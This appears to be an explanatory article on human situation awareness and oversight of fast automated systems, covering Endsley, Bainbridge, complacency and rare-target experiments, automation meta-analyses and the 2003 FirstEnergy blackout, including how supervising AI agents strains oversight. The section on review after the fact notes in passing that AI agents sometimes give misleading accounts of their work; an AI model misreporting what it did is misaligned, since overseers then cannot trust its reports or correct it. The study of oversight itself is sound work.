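# Human awareness and oversight of fast automated systems in large organisations

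## What it means to be aware of a fast automated system

Human oversight of an automated system means watching and checking it, and stopping or overruling it when something goes wrong. Large organisations depend on this oversight because many of their systems act on their own, often faster than anyone can follow. Control software balances power grids, trading systems send orders within thousandths of a second, and AI agents (AI models that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one) edit files and move data while their users do something else.

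Suppose a company's software moves customer records between data centres at night. The software logs every transfer, a dashboard shows the traffic, an alarm appears whenever there is a new destination, and a rota lists the engineer on duty. All of this is formal monitoring, and an auditor could confirm that each part is in place. At two in the morning, the engineer glances at the dashboard, sees a busy network and assumes the records are going to their usual destinations, but some have started going somewhere else. Actual awareness is what the engineer understands at that moment, and the log and the rota do not guarantee it.

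### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, an American engineer who works on human factors (the study of how people and machines work together), gave the term "situation awareness" its first formal definition in 1988. Endsley divides it into three levels, each of which builds on the one before: perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding what that means, and projecting what will happen next.

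In the company above, the software has begun to put customer records into a queue with an unfamiliar address. An engineer who sees that address on the screen has reached the level of perception. The engineer reaches comprehension by working out that the address belongs to an outside contractor and that the records include bank details, so this cannot be ordinary rerouting around a failed link. The engineer reaches projection by realising that the records will leave the company's network at 02:12, after which nobody can call them back.

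An engineer with partial awareness can still fail. One may notice the address but mistake it for a detour. Another may fully understand the problem but, not knowing about 02:12, spend twenty minutes writing a careful report. Projection matters a good deal with fast systems because people use it to judge how long they have.

Critics of the concept of situation awareness say it can lead to circular reasoning. An investigator infers from operators' mistakes that they lost awareness, then uses that loss to explain the mistakes. Readers of accident reports can avoid this by looking for evidence of what people knew that does not depend on how things turned out, such as a recorded phone call or a message sent at the time.

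### How automation wears awareness down

When a machine runs a process, the people watching it don't have to follow it as closely as they would if they ran it by hand. They tend to lose track of it and, in time, lose the skill of running it themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley lists causes including poor vigilance, misplaced trust, changes in the feedback operators receive, and the passive way people take in a process they are not controlling. Endsley describes a resulting "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes overseers less likely to know the critical facts, or to be able to take over, when they need to.

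Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions and overlook evidence against them. It is a fault of judgement, and it can affect someone who is looking straight at the screen. If the routing software labels the contractor's address "approved" and the engineer lets it through despite a list on the desk showing that the contract ended last year, the engineer has made what psychologists call an error of commission. If the engineer assumes that nothing is wrong because no alarm has appeared, the error is one of omission.

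*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic account of how people end up in this position, dealing mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. It argues that designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails. These takeovers are rare and hard, and the automation has removed the practice needed to do them well. An operator who once ran the plant smoothly may become inexperienced again after a long spell of watching, yet a takeover requires more skill than an ordinary shift because something has usually already gone wrong.

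Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The people who watched the automated plants of the early 1980s could draw on their experience of running them by hand, but their successors would never have that experience. She therefore suggested, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

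Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies from 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that operators see the trend only when it is too late to correct.

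Bainbridge calls it an impossible task to monitor a computer that weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. No operator, however diligent, can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is hard to say why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

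*Ironies of Automation* reasons from other people's studies and does not measure how much awareness is lost. Later laboratory experiments set out to measure this. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that the original warnings still apply to AI and adds five more ironies, including the difficulty of understanding an AI system and of recognising its limits.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents. Someone who supervises an agent has to follow its plan, its choice of tools, its written reasoning and its exchanges with other software, all of which arrive faster than anyone can properly review them. They also argue that using AI weakens the critical judgement that supervision needs. This claim rests partly on early studies and users' own reports, so it is less secure than the older findings on vigilance. One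 objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, often in the middle of a plan that is already running. This difference is a good reason to expect a heavier mental load, but it does not show how much of that load people could learn to handle.

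### Before, during and after

Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight broadly, as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Companies that report "human oversight" may therefore mean quite different arrangements. For a fast system, when the person gets involved matters more than any other difference between them.

Under prior approval, the system proposes an action and waits for approval. This is the strongest arrangement in theory, because the action cannot do harm before it is approved. But users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Prior approval also protects only against actions for which somebody thought to require it, and in the example nobody had thought of the contractor's queue.

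Live supervision lets the system keep running while a person watches and can step in. It interrupts less and can catch mistakes early. But it depends on sustained attention, which people are bad at, and the system keeps going while the watcher thinks.

Review after the fact removes the time pressure. An auditor can compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw log, which is worth doing because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. By then, though, any records the agent sent out have already left the organisation. A review can prevent the next loss, but it can limit this one only if somebody can still undo the action.

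### Five steps and a time budget

A sign of trouble is useful only if the system records it and delivers it to a person, who then notices it, understands it and acts on it. Safety engineers have long divided this process in similar ways. NUREG-2114, a report by a research team at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, sorts the mental work of plant operators into noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork.

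Recording and delivery belong on the list because equipment can fail as well as people. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats an alarm that protects against a major accident as a chain running from the sensor and the device that announces the alarm, through the operator's response, to the equipment that carries out that response. If any part fails, the protection fails. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, for instance, the operator never received the alarm for an overfilling tank because a level sensor had failed.

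All five steps also have to fit into the time budget, which is the time between the first available sign of trouble and the harm to be prevented. If the system records the sign at once, the condition is:

**delivery + noticing + understanding + deciding + stopping < time budget**

Process engineers work with a close relative of this quantity, the "process safety time". Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, first estimate it with a simple formula:

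**process safety time = (value at which harm occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change**

They then refine the figure with a computer simulation, since real processes seldom change at a steady rate. One of their cases, from the design of a chemical plant, is a compressor whose outlet normally runs at 62°C. The alarm sounds at 80°C and the equipment's limit is 120°C. If the outlet heated at a steady rate, nearly a third of the time it took to reach the limit would pass before the alarm sounded, so the choice of alarm threshold affects how much time is left for a person to respond.

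Akintoye and Harrow simulated three such faults: the overheating compressor, a column under too much pressure and a column draining empty. An industry guide recommends giving operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. All three left far less than that, and the two engineers concluded that an alarm could not count as effective protection against any of them. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* gives the principle behind such a judgement: an alarm should come early enough for operators to carry out a defined response before the situation escalates.

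In another NRC study, analysts simulated reactor faults that required an operator to start safety equipment by hand. They calculated how late the operator could act and still meet the safety criteria, and found that the time available exceeded the time needed.

The same test applies to the night-time data transfer. The numbers here are invented. The software puts the first record into the contractor's queue at 02:00 and the queue is sent at 02:12, so the time budget is 12 minutes. Until 02:12, a single command will empty the queue.

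| Step | Time taken | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm reaches the engineer's screen | 10 seconds | 02:00:10 |
| The engineer notices it | 50 seconds | 02:01:00 |
| The engineer understands it | 14 minutes | 02:15:00 |
| The duty manager decides to stop the transfer | 3 minutes | 02:18:00 |
| The command empties the queue | 1 minute | 02:19:00 |

The response takes 19 minutes and comes 7 minutes too late. Making the alarm instantaneous would save only ten seconds, because almost all the delay comes from the engineer working out what the alarm means. The software raises dozens of alarms a night for harmless detours, so the engineer spends 4 minutes looking for a failed link, then 3 minutes finding out who owns the address, and then 7 minutes reaching a colleague who knows what the records contain. If the alarm message named the owner of the address and the type of data, the engineer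 could skip the last two steps and the whole response would take 9 minutes, with 3 to spare.

Alternatively, the company could let the engineer empty the queue first and investigate afterwards. That would take 2 minutes but would interrupt many harmless transfers.

Some failures leave too little time for any human response. Bainbridge argues that when a failure develops within seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. When a failure develops somewhat more slowly, operators can gain time with a first response that they have practised often on a realistic simulator.

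### When knowledge and authority sit with different people

In a small firm, one person might see the unusual address, recognise the contractor's name and stop the transfer. In the example, this takes three people. The night engineer sees the alarm, a colleague on another team knows that the records contain bank details, and only the duty manager is allowed to stop a transfer that the morning's payments depend on. Reaching the colleague and waiting for the manager's decision take up 10 of the 19 minutes.

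Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority and knowledge to act on it. Each escalation repeats some of the five steps, because the message has to reach the next person, who has to notice it among other messages and make sense of it without having seen the screen. Detail gets lost on the way, so "Unknown address in the transfer queue" may arrive as "network query, not urgent", and the manager who reads it has received the warning but is still unaware of the problem.

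Being senior does not make someone aware of what the system is doing either. Bainbridge points out that a supervisor whom the operator calls in also cannot take over unless they have kept up the relevant knowledge and skills. Even a capable supervisor needs time to catch up. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a manager woken by a phone call at 02:15 does not have that time.

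Organisations often have sound reasons for dividing the work in this way. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the people who oversee AI agents have the expertise to evaluate the agents' output and do not benefit when it goes through. Both recommendations improve judgement, but when the expert, the independent reviewer and the person authorised to stop the system are different people, each handover uses up some of the same 12 minutes.

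## Laboratory experiments on noticing when automation fails

Psychologists can test Bainbridge's claim that people are poor at monitoring automatic systems. They sit someone in front of a simulated cockpit or control room, let the automation run for a while, make it fail, and record whether the person notices.

Ten years after *Ironies of Automation*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published an early and influential test, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They tested 40 people in two experiments with a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the first, participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. Over four half-hour sessions, the routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants,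 at either a low or a high level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures. Parasuraman and colleagues called this automation-induced complacency. The constant routines included both good and poor ones, which suggests that steadiness itself contributed to the missed failures, since people who have just watched a routine get worse have a reason to keep checking it.

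In the second experiment, a separate group had no tracking or fuel tasks and only had to monitor. They detected failures very efficiently, and the reliability of the routine made no difference. This matters for rotas, because an engineer who watches a dashboard while answering messages and writing up yesterday's fault is in the condition where detection fell. But each session lasted only half an hour, so the monitoring-only result does not show that anyone could monitor this well through a night shift.

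### Rare targets

Experimenters have to make the automation fail fairly often, or they would record too few misses to analyse. Real systems may run for months between serious faults. Jeremy Wolfe, an American vision researcher, and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by asking people to search images for a target and varying how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

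Suppose an engineer checks 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are going to the wrong place. The engineer would miss 30 of them at the 30% rate but only 7 at the 7% rate, even though the wrong transfers would be equally hard to see in both cases.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers looking out for hazards, not only in students looking at artificial pictures. Real targets can be very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a figure of three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America.

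Researchers disagree about why people miss rare things. People may stop searching too early because they have learned that there is usually nothing to find, or they may need stronger evidence before an item catches their attention. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* supports the second explanation for moving displays, which resemble a live dashboard more than a still X-ray does. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. If attention is the problem, telling people to look for longer will not help much.

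*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven ways Wolfe's group tried to reduce the misses. Neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having two people search together helped. Misses fell only when the researchers interrupted the long runs of mostly empty images with bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This also made people raise more false alarms.

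The failure of paired searching is a problem for the many organisations that treat a second reviewer as a safeguard. If each reviewer misses 30% of the targets and their misses are independent, both should miss only 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3). But misses are unlikely to be independent if each person relaxes because the other is looking, or if both find the same targets hard to see. A company that relies on two reviewers ought to measure how many targets the pair catches together.

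The bursts of frequent targets resemble drills in which a company plants harmless anomalies for its staff to find. Alternatively, software could filter the transfers and show the engineer a short list on which perhaps half the entries are real problems. For a person working through a queue of alerts, alert precision (the share of alerts that point to a real problem) is the same as Wolfe's target rate. The filter will also discard some real problems, so the gain in the engineer's attention has to outweigh those losses.

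These experiments don't establish how often people would miss unexpected routing in a data centre. Such routing may be far rarer than one case in a hundred, and a line recording it in a live log can scroll away before anyone reads it, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on.

### How researchers measure awareness

A missed malfunction shows that somebody failed to respond. It does not show what that person believed was happening, which is what researchers need to know if they want to test a theory about awareness. Endsley's method for finding out is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. It works as follows:

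1. Researchers work out what an operator needs to know to do the job, and write questions about perception, understanding and projection.
2. They start the simulation, then freeze it at a moment the participant cannot predict and blank the screens.
3. The participant answers a set of the questions from memory.
4. The simulation starts again, and the researchers may freeze it several more times.
5. They compare the answers with the simulator's own record of the moment it stopped, and calculate the share that were right.

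In a simulation of the night-time transfer, a researcher might freeze the screen at 02:06 and ask a perception question, such as which addresses have data waiting. The engineer might answer correctly but still be unable to say which queue holds bank details, or when it will leave. The score would then show, before any harm had occurred, that the engineer had seen the address without grasping what it meant. SAGAT therefore partly answers the charge of circular reasoning.

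Freezing the system to question participants is practical only in simulators, because nobody can freeze a working power grid. The questions may also hint at what participants should watch after the restart. And because the method relies on memory, it may underrate competent engineers who remember very little because they know exactly which screen to consult.

Self-ratings are much easier to collect. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, for example, participants rate aspects of their own understanding on a questionnaire. But people who have missed something usually don't know they missed it. The engineer who mistakes the contractor's address for a detour could honestly report a clear picture of the network. The outcome can also skew ratings taken at the end, because people who know that things went well may decide that they must have understood what was going on.

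Researchers can avoid relying on participants' judgements of themselves by introducing a fault and timing how long each participant takes to act. But this time combines noticing, understanding and deciding. In the invented example, researchers would have recorded only the 19-minute total, not the 14 minutes spent working out what the alarm meant. A quick response can also mislead if the participant guessed.

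Researchers have developed so many competing measures of situation awareness that *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) reviews the systematic reviews of them. The safest approach is to look for agreement between measures with different faults.

### More automation and worse recovery

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied the out-of-the-loop problem by measuring people's awareness and response time. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a decision. The researchers varied how much control participants kept over the task, then made the expert system fail. Participants with low awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The amount of control participants had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

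Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was that people had changed from working through the problem to passively receiving an answer. If so, a person can watch the screen attentively and still be poorly prepared to take over. Greater vigilance would not solve that problem, although it might reduce the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues observed.

Single experiments on this subject often contradict one another, partly because they are small. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) that members of the same group published in 2014. "DOA" stands for degree of automation. The "lumberjack effect" is their name for a trade-off in which people perform better with more automation while it works but worse when it fails, just as taller trees have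 further to fall.

The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. A system counts as more automated if it does more of these jobs or leaves the person less say in any of them. In the data centre, software that highlights an unfamiliar address would be less automated than software that also recommends blocking it, and software that blocks it without asking would be the most automated of the three.

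Because few of the original papers reported the sizes of their effects, the researchers worked with rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau. Leaving aside ties, this is:

**tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs**

Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, which makes three pairs. If people recover worse with the higher degree of automation in two of the pairs and better in the third, tau is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.33. A tau of −1 would mean that every increase in automation went with worse recovery. These are the averages across the experiments:

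| What researchers measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The routine benefit is the clearest result. The effect on awareness is less clear. Five of the 11 experiments suggested a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The awareness figure also partly overlaps with performance, because it combines direct measures such as SAGAT with errors that the researchers took as signs of poor awareness. Tau records only order, so these numbers don't show how many extra seconds people needed or how many more failures they missed.

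The trade-off was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also helped to choose the action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Several of the six never tested a breakdown, so the second figure comes from very few experiments. The result still fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because people who have to choose the action must keep thinking about the situation.

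Their 1995 experiment had also encouraged the view that a medium level of automation is best. The meta-analysis does not support such a simple rule, since each increase in automation seemed to bring some further risk. It makes the narrower recommendation that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from failure is a serious concern. To follow this advice, a company whose system acts in thousandths of a second would have to slow the system down or restrict what it can do alone.

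### Whether awareness explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that terms such as "complacency" and "situation awareness" resemble folk explanations. The terms replace one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into parts that researchers could study. For example, saying that an operator missed a fault because of complacency explains nothing if complacency is defined as failing to check for faults. Explanations like this are also hard to disprove, and people stretch them to cover very different situations.

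Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concept of situation awareness. They argued that researchers can measure it separately from performance, and that one can be good when the other is poor. A pilot may understand a problem but lack the skill to fix it, or may miss a problem that turns out to do no harm. They also argued that the concept is useful for diagnosis. Taking work away helps an operator who has too much to do, while a better display may help one who has time but cannot see what the machine is doing.

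*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, offers some support for their position. It found a moderate positive link between awareness and task performance. The link should be much stronger if awareness were only another name for doing well, and absent if awareness had no bearing on results.

Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still applies when nobody measured awareness at the time. In those cases, "the operator lost situation awareness" is a guess about someone's mind, and it can turn attention away from a broken alarm or an unreadable screen. It would be more useful to report that the operator last saw a correct reading at a certain time and could not have known that the display had since frozen.

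### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Other critics of the lumberjack effect accept the usual measures but say that the prediction fails among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used participants other than students. Three of those four measured awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation.

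Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear plant carried out realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled a failure.

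Wickens and colleagues replied that this was a poor test of their claim, mainly because the simulated fault was a plant valve that would not close, while the procedure system kept working. Their theory concerns what happens when the automation itself fails or gives bad advice. A reliable procedure system could well make a faulty valve easier to deal with.

Wickens and colleagues also objected to the awareness measure. Crews had judged how important various plant readings were at a given moment, but they noted that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Under SAGAT, crews would have had to report the position. They added that the study had no measure of routine performance, and that with eight crews in each condition it might have been too small to detect a difference in how crews handled the failure.

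A small sample cannot easily explain why awareness went up, though. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reported that the effect was large but that its p-value was 0.05, right at the usual threshold for significance. They defended their measure by pointing out that it had responded to changes of scenario in other experiments. But they also reported that the operators' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop difficulties did fit the lumberjack prediction.

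With more automation, the crews scored higher on awareness but felt more out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to the score, while Wickens and colleagues thought the crews' self-ratings deserved more. Self-ratings are weak evidence for the reasons given above, but the awareness score measured whether crews knew what mattered more than whether they knew what was happening. The experiment does not show which view is right.

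Jamieson and Skraaning had evidence from two other studies. In an experiment on a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming awareness or the response to failures. However, most participants were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers selected 17 episodes in which operators had probably lost track of what was happening, had specialists examine them, and concluded that the expected harm had not occurred.

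Results from nuclear studies are mixed. The engineer Qing Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures, and found that the more automated ones improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered awareness.

The lumberjack effect may not hold in every control room, and the evidence that automation impairs recovery from failures is stronger for simple tasks than for professional ones. But many people who supervise new software have had far less training than a reactor operator. Someone who was given an AI agent last month with an hour's introduction may have more in common with the students in these experiments than with a trained operator.

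### From one operator to an organisation

The findings on divided attention and rare failures should carry over best to organisations, where people with other work to do routinely watch systems that seldom fail. The numerical results carry over less well, because a participant in a half-hour session knows that somebody is observing and that something may well go wrong, whereas an engineer in the third year of night shifts has good reason to expect a quiet night.

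Laboratory tasks also leave out delivery and escalation, because the malfunction appears on the participant's own screen and the participant can usually respond without asking anyone. These experiments can estimate how long one person takes to notice and understand a fault, but not how long a company's handovers take.

Supervising AI adds difficulties that the older experiments did not include. Macnamara (2026) observes that early research on automation bias used systems that followed fixed rules, so the same input always produced the same output. AI systems adapt to new inputs, and many of them imitate expert judgement. Macnamara suggests that people may therefore be especially inclined to favour information from an AI over that from a person, even when the AI is less accurate. A supervisor also learns less from a system's past behaviour when the system may respond differently next time.

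AI agents often choose actions and carry them out, and the 2014 meta-analysis found the worst recovery from failures with this kind of automation. That is a reason for concern, though the experiments it covered did not involve such agents. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and argue that several features of agents together make supervision harder. Their workings are hard to observe, they change as they gather information, and they pass work to other agents, which leaves the operator less time to intervene.

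Richard and colleagues did not assess whether anyone can supervise such systems well. They treat this as a property of the operator and the system together, and say that measuring it requires experiments with people, which lay outside their review. Researchers might be able to measure it with a version of SAGAT. They could freeze an agent partway through a job and ask its supervisor which files it has changed, what access it now has and what it will do next. To study an organisation, they would also have to ask the same questions of the colleague who knows what the data contain and the manager who can stop the job, while all three carry on with their usual work.

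## The FirstEnergy control room in 2003, where the alarms failed silently

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, spread across eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some places had no electricity for four days. The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room had stopped working almost two hours before the blackout, and the operators did not know.

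The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Its investigators had recordings of the control rooms' telephone calls, which show what people believed before anyone knew there would be a blackout.

### What grid operators watch

Grid operators keep generation in step with demand, hold voltages within limits and keep lines from carrying more power than they safely can. Nobody can follow all the readings from across the network at once, so software collects them and raises an alarm when a switch opens or a measurement crosses a limit. If the alarms stop working, operators can still check the readings themselves, screen by screen, but they need to know that the alarms have failed.

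Operators also have to prepare for the next failure. When a line trips (disconnects automatically), its power shifts at once to the remaining lines. Industry rules therefore required the grid to withstand the loss of any one line or power plant, and gave operators 30 minutes after a loss to restore that margin. Contingency analysis software simulates possible losses to test whether the margin still exists. FirstEnergy did not run it routinely, and nobody ran it after a large generating unit on Lake Erie shut down at 13:31 that afternoon.

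### The afternoon by the clock

The last valid alarm came in at about 14:14. FirstEnergy's later analysis suggested that the alarm program had stalled on a single event while new data queued up. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring companies.

At 14:27, the Star-South Canton power line touched a tree, tripped and reconnected itself. American Electric Power (AEP), which owned the other end of the line, rang five minutes later to ask about it, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. At 14:51, the control room staff discussed the call and worried that they had no sign of the event, but they did not pursue it.

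The main server running the alarm program failed at 14:41. The system automatically moved everything, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup, which failed at 14:54. Each failure sent a page to the IT staff, who began repairs without telling the control room. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Some paper charts on the wall kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines. Somebody mentioned "flatlining" in a recorded call at 15:01, but the investigators found no sign that any operator had noticed or reported the flat lines on the charts.

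At 15:05, the Harding-Chamberlin line, one of the main routes for power into Cleveland, hit an overgrown tree and tripped while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Three minutes later, the IT staff finished restarting the main server. Diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program was still frozen, and the staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

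A second major line, Hanna-Juniper, hit a tree at 15:32. Star-South Canton tripped for good at 15:41. Their power moved onto smaller lines, which overloaded, sagged and began to fail.

At 15:42, an operator told the IT staff that nothing seemed to be updating and that "we've got something seriously sick". This is the first firm evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer fault, about an hour and a half after it began. Three minutes later, the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency. The staff considered a complete restart but decided against it because they would have had even less information while it ran. A complete restart the next morning fixed the alarm fault.

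At 16:05:57, the overloaded Sammis-Star line tripped. The Task Force identified this as the last chance to prevent the cascade, in which each failure overloaded other equipment faster than people could respond. By 16:13, 508 generating units had shut down.

### Why the telephone calls did not correct the picture

AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm that the Star-South Canton line had tripped at 14:27. FirstEnergy's operator replied that they saw no problem, since they had no trouble or alarms at their end. This is the error of omission described earlier, but the operator also treated the lack of alarms as evidence against AEP's report, which would have been sound reasoning if the alarms had been working.

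The silence was itself a sign of trouble. NERC, the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability rules, noted in its 2004 investigation that scores of routine alarms would normally have printed during those 90 minutes. Even 40 alarms, spread evenly, would mean one every two and a quarter minutes, so 15 minutes without any should have looked strange. The operators also had some reason to distrust the system because its alarms had failed before.

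But each caller knew only part of what was happening. AEP's technician confirmed the 14:27 trip on site, yet AEP decided for the time being to treat its own equipment's record as a fluke. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes but could not say what had caused them. "It's got to be in distribution, or something like that, or somebody else's problem," one FirstEnergy operator concluded. A tree-trimming crew saw the Hanna-Juniper fault but named a different line when they reported it at 15:45. The operator could see power flowing on that line, so their report of a real fault looked mistaken.

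At 15:56, PJM, which coordinated the neighbouring region's grid, warned FirstEnergy that the Sammis-Star line was dangerously overloaded. FirstEnergy could not confirm the overload. Its emergency limit for the line was about a fifth higher than the limit PJM was using. FirstEnergy's staff still suspected that AEP had lost something important.

The operators might have learned more from these calls if they had shared what they heard. The operator responsible for voltages sat across the hall from those responsible for transmission, and each desk kept its own handwritten log. One log records the loss of alarms at 14:14 and another at 15:45, though the operators may have written either entry later. Unlike many control rooms, this one had no wall map showing every major line and plant. Its operators had learned on the job and had never experienced a major disturbance or trained for one on a simulator.

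### The regional coordinator's own lost tools

FirstEnergy's regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), should have been able to spot what the utility missed. It relied on a state estimator, a program that combines readings from the grid with a mathematical model to work out the condition of every line. At about 12:15, the program began producing bad results because the model wrongly showed a failed line as working. An analyst turned off the program's automatic runs, which were set for every five minutes, and corrected the error, but then forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch.

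MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the program failed again because the model was missing another line failure. This one was in southern Ohio and had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy. At 15:09, an operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, and 20 minutes passed before anyone rang PJM to check. The software returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

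When the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped, MISO received a signal that certain circuit breakers had changed status, but operators had to look up which line those breakers belonged to. They did not learn that the line had failed until they went through the log that evening. MISO had no signed agreement giving it authority over FirstEnergy, although NERC held that MISO should have issued instructions anyway.

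At 15:35, AEP and PJM began arranging to cut 350 megawatts of scheduled power transfers to relieve the Star-South Canton line, unaware that the Hanna-Juniper line had already tripped. Most such cuts were for 25 to 50 megawatts, so the operators stopped to check why this one was so large, and Star-South Canton tripped during the discussion. The cut would have helped very little anyway, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

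### How much time there was

The time budget ended at 16:05:57. How much of it remained depends on which sign of trouble somebody might have acted on.

| Time | Sign | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarms stop | 112 |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails and pages the IT staff | 72 |
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin trips | 60 |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper trips | 34 |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that the system is failing | 24 |
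| 15:56 | PJM warns about Sammis-Star | 10 |

The investigators' simulations showed that the grid could still withstand any single further loss until 15:05. Counting from then, the operators had an hour to act. Sensors recorded the failure of the Harding-Chamberlin line, but the alarm program did not alert the operators. At Knight Capital in 2012, by contrast, warnings arrived but nobody read them, and in the 2026 case involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, people read warnings but did not escalate them.

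The computer fault got further through the five steps. The pages reached the IT staff, who noticed them and understood that the servers had failed. But the staff did not realise that the alarm program had stalled 40 minutes earlier, and they did not tell the operators about the servers. A call to the control room at 14:54 would have given the operators more than ten minutes' warning before the first major line was lost, enough time to start checking the screens by hand.

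Even if the operators had known about the problem, they would have had to shed load to prevent the blackout, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest. The trees made it unlikely that the failed lines could be put back into service, and changing which power plants supplied the area would not have been enough. The Task Force calculated that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped would have averted the blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load. NERC put the figure at 2,000 megawatts after the loss of Star-South Canton, rising to 2,500 after a substation failed at 15:59.

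FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding that would have dealt with this emergency, and it could disconnect few customers by remote control. Even if its operators had understood the whole problem at 15:42, they might have run out of time to act. NERC later ordered FirstEnergy to develop the ability to shed 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes, which would have given those operators about 14 minutes to decide.

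### The other causes

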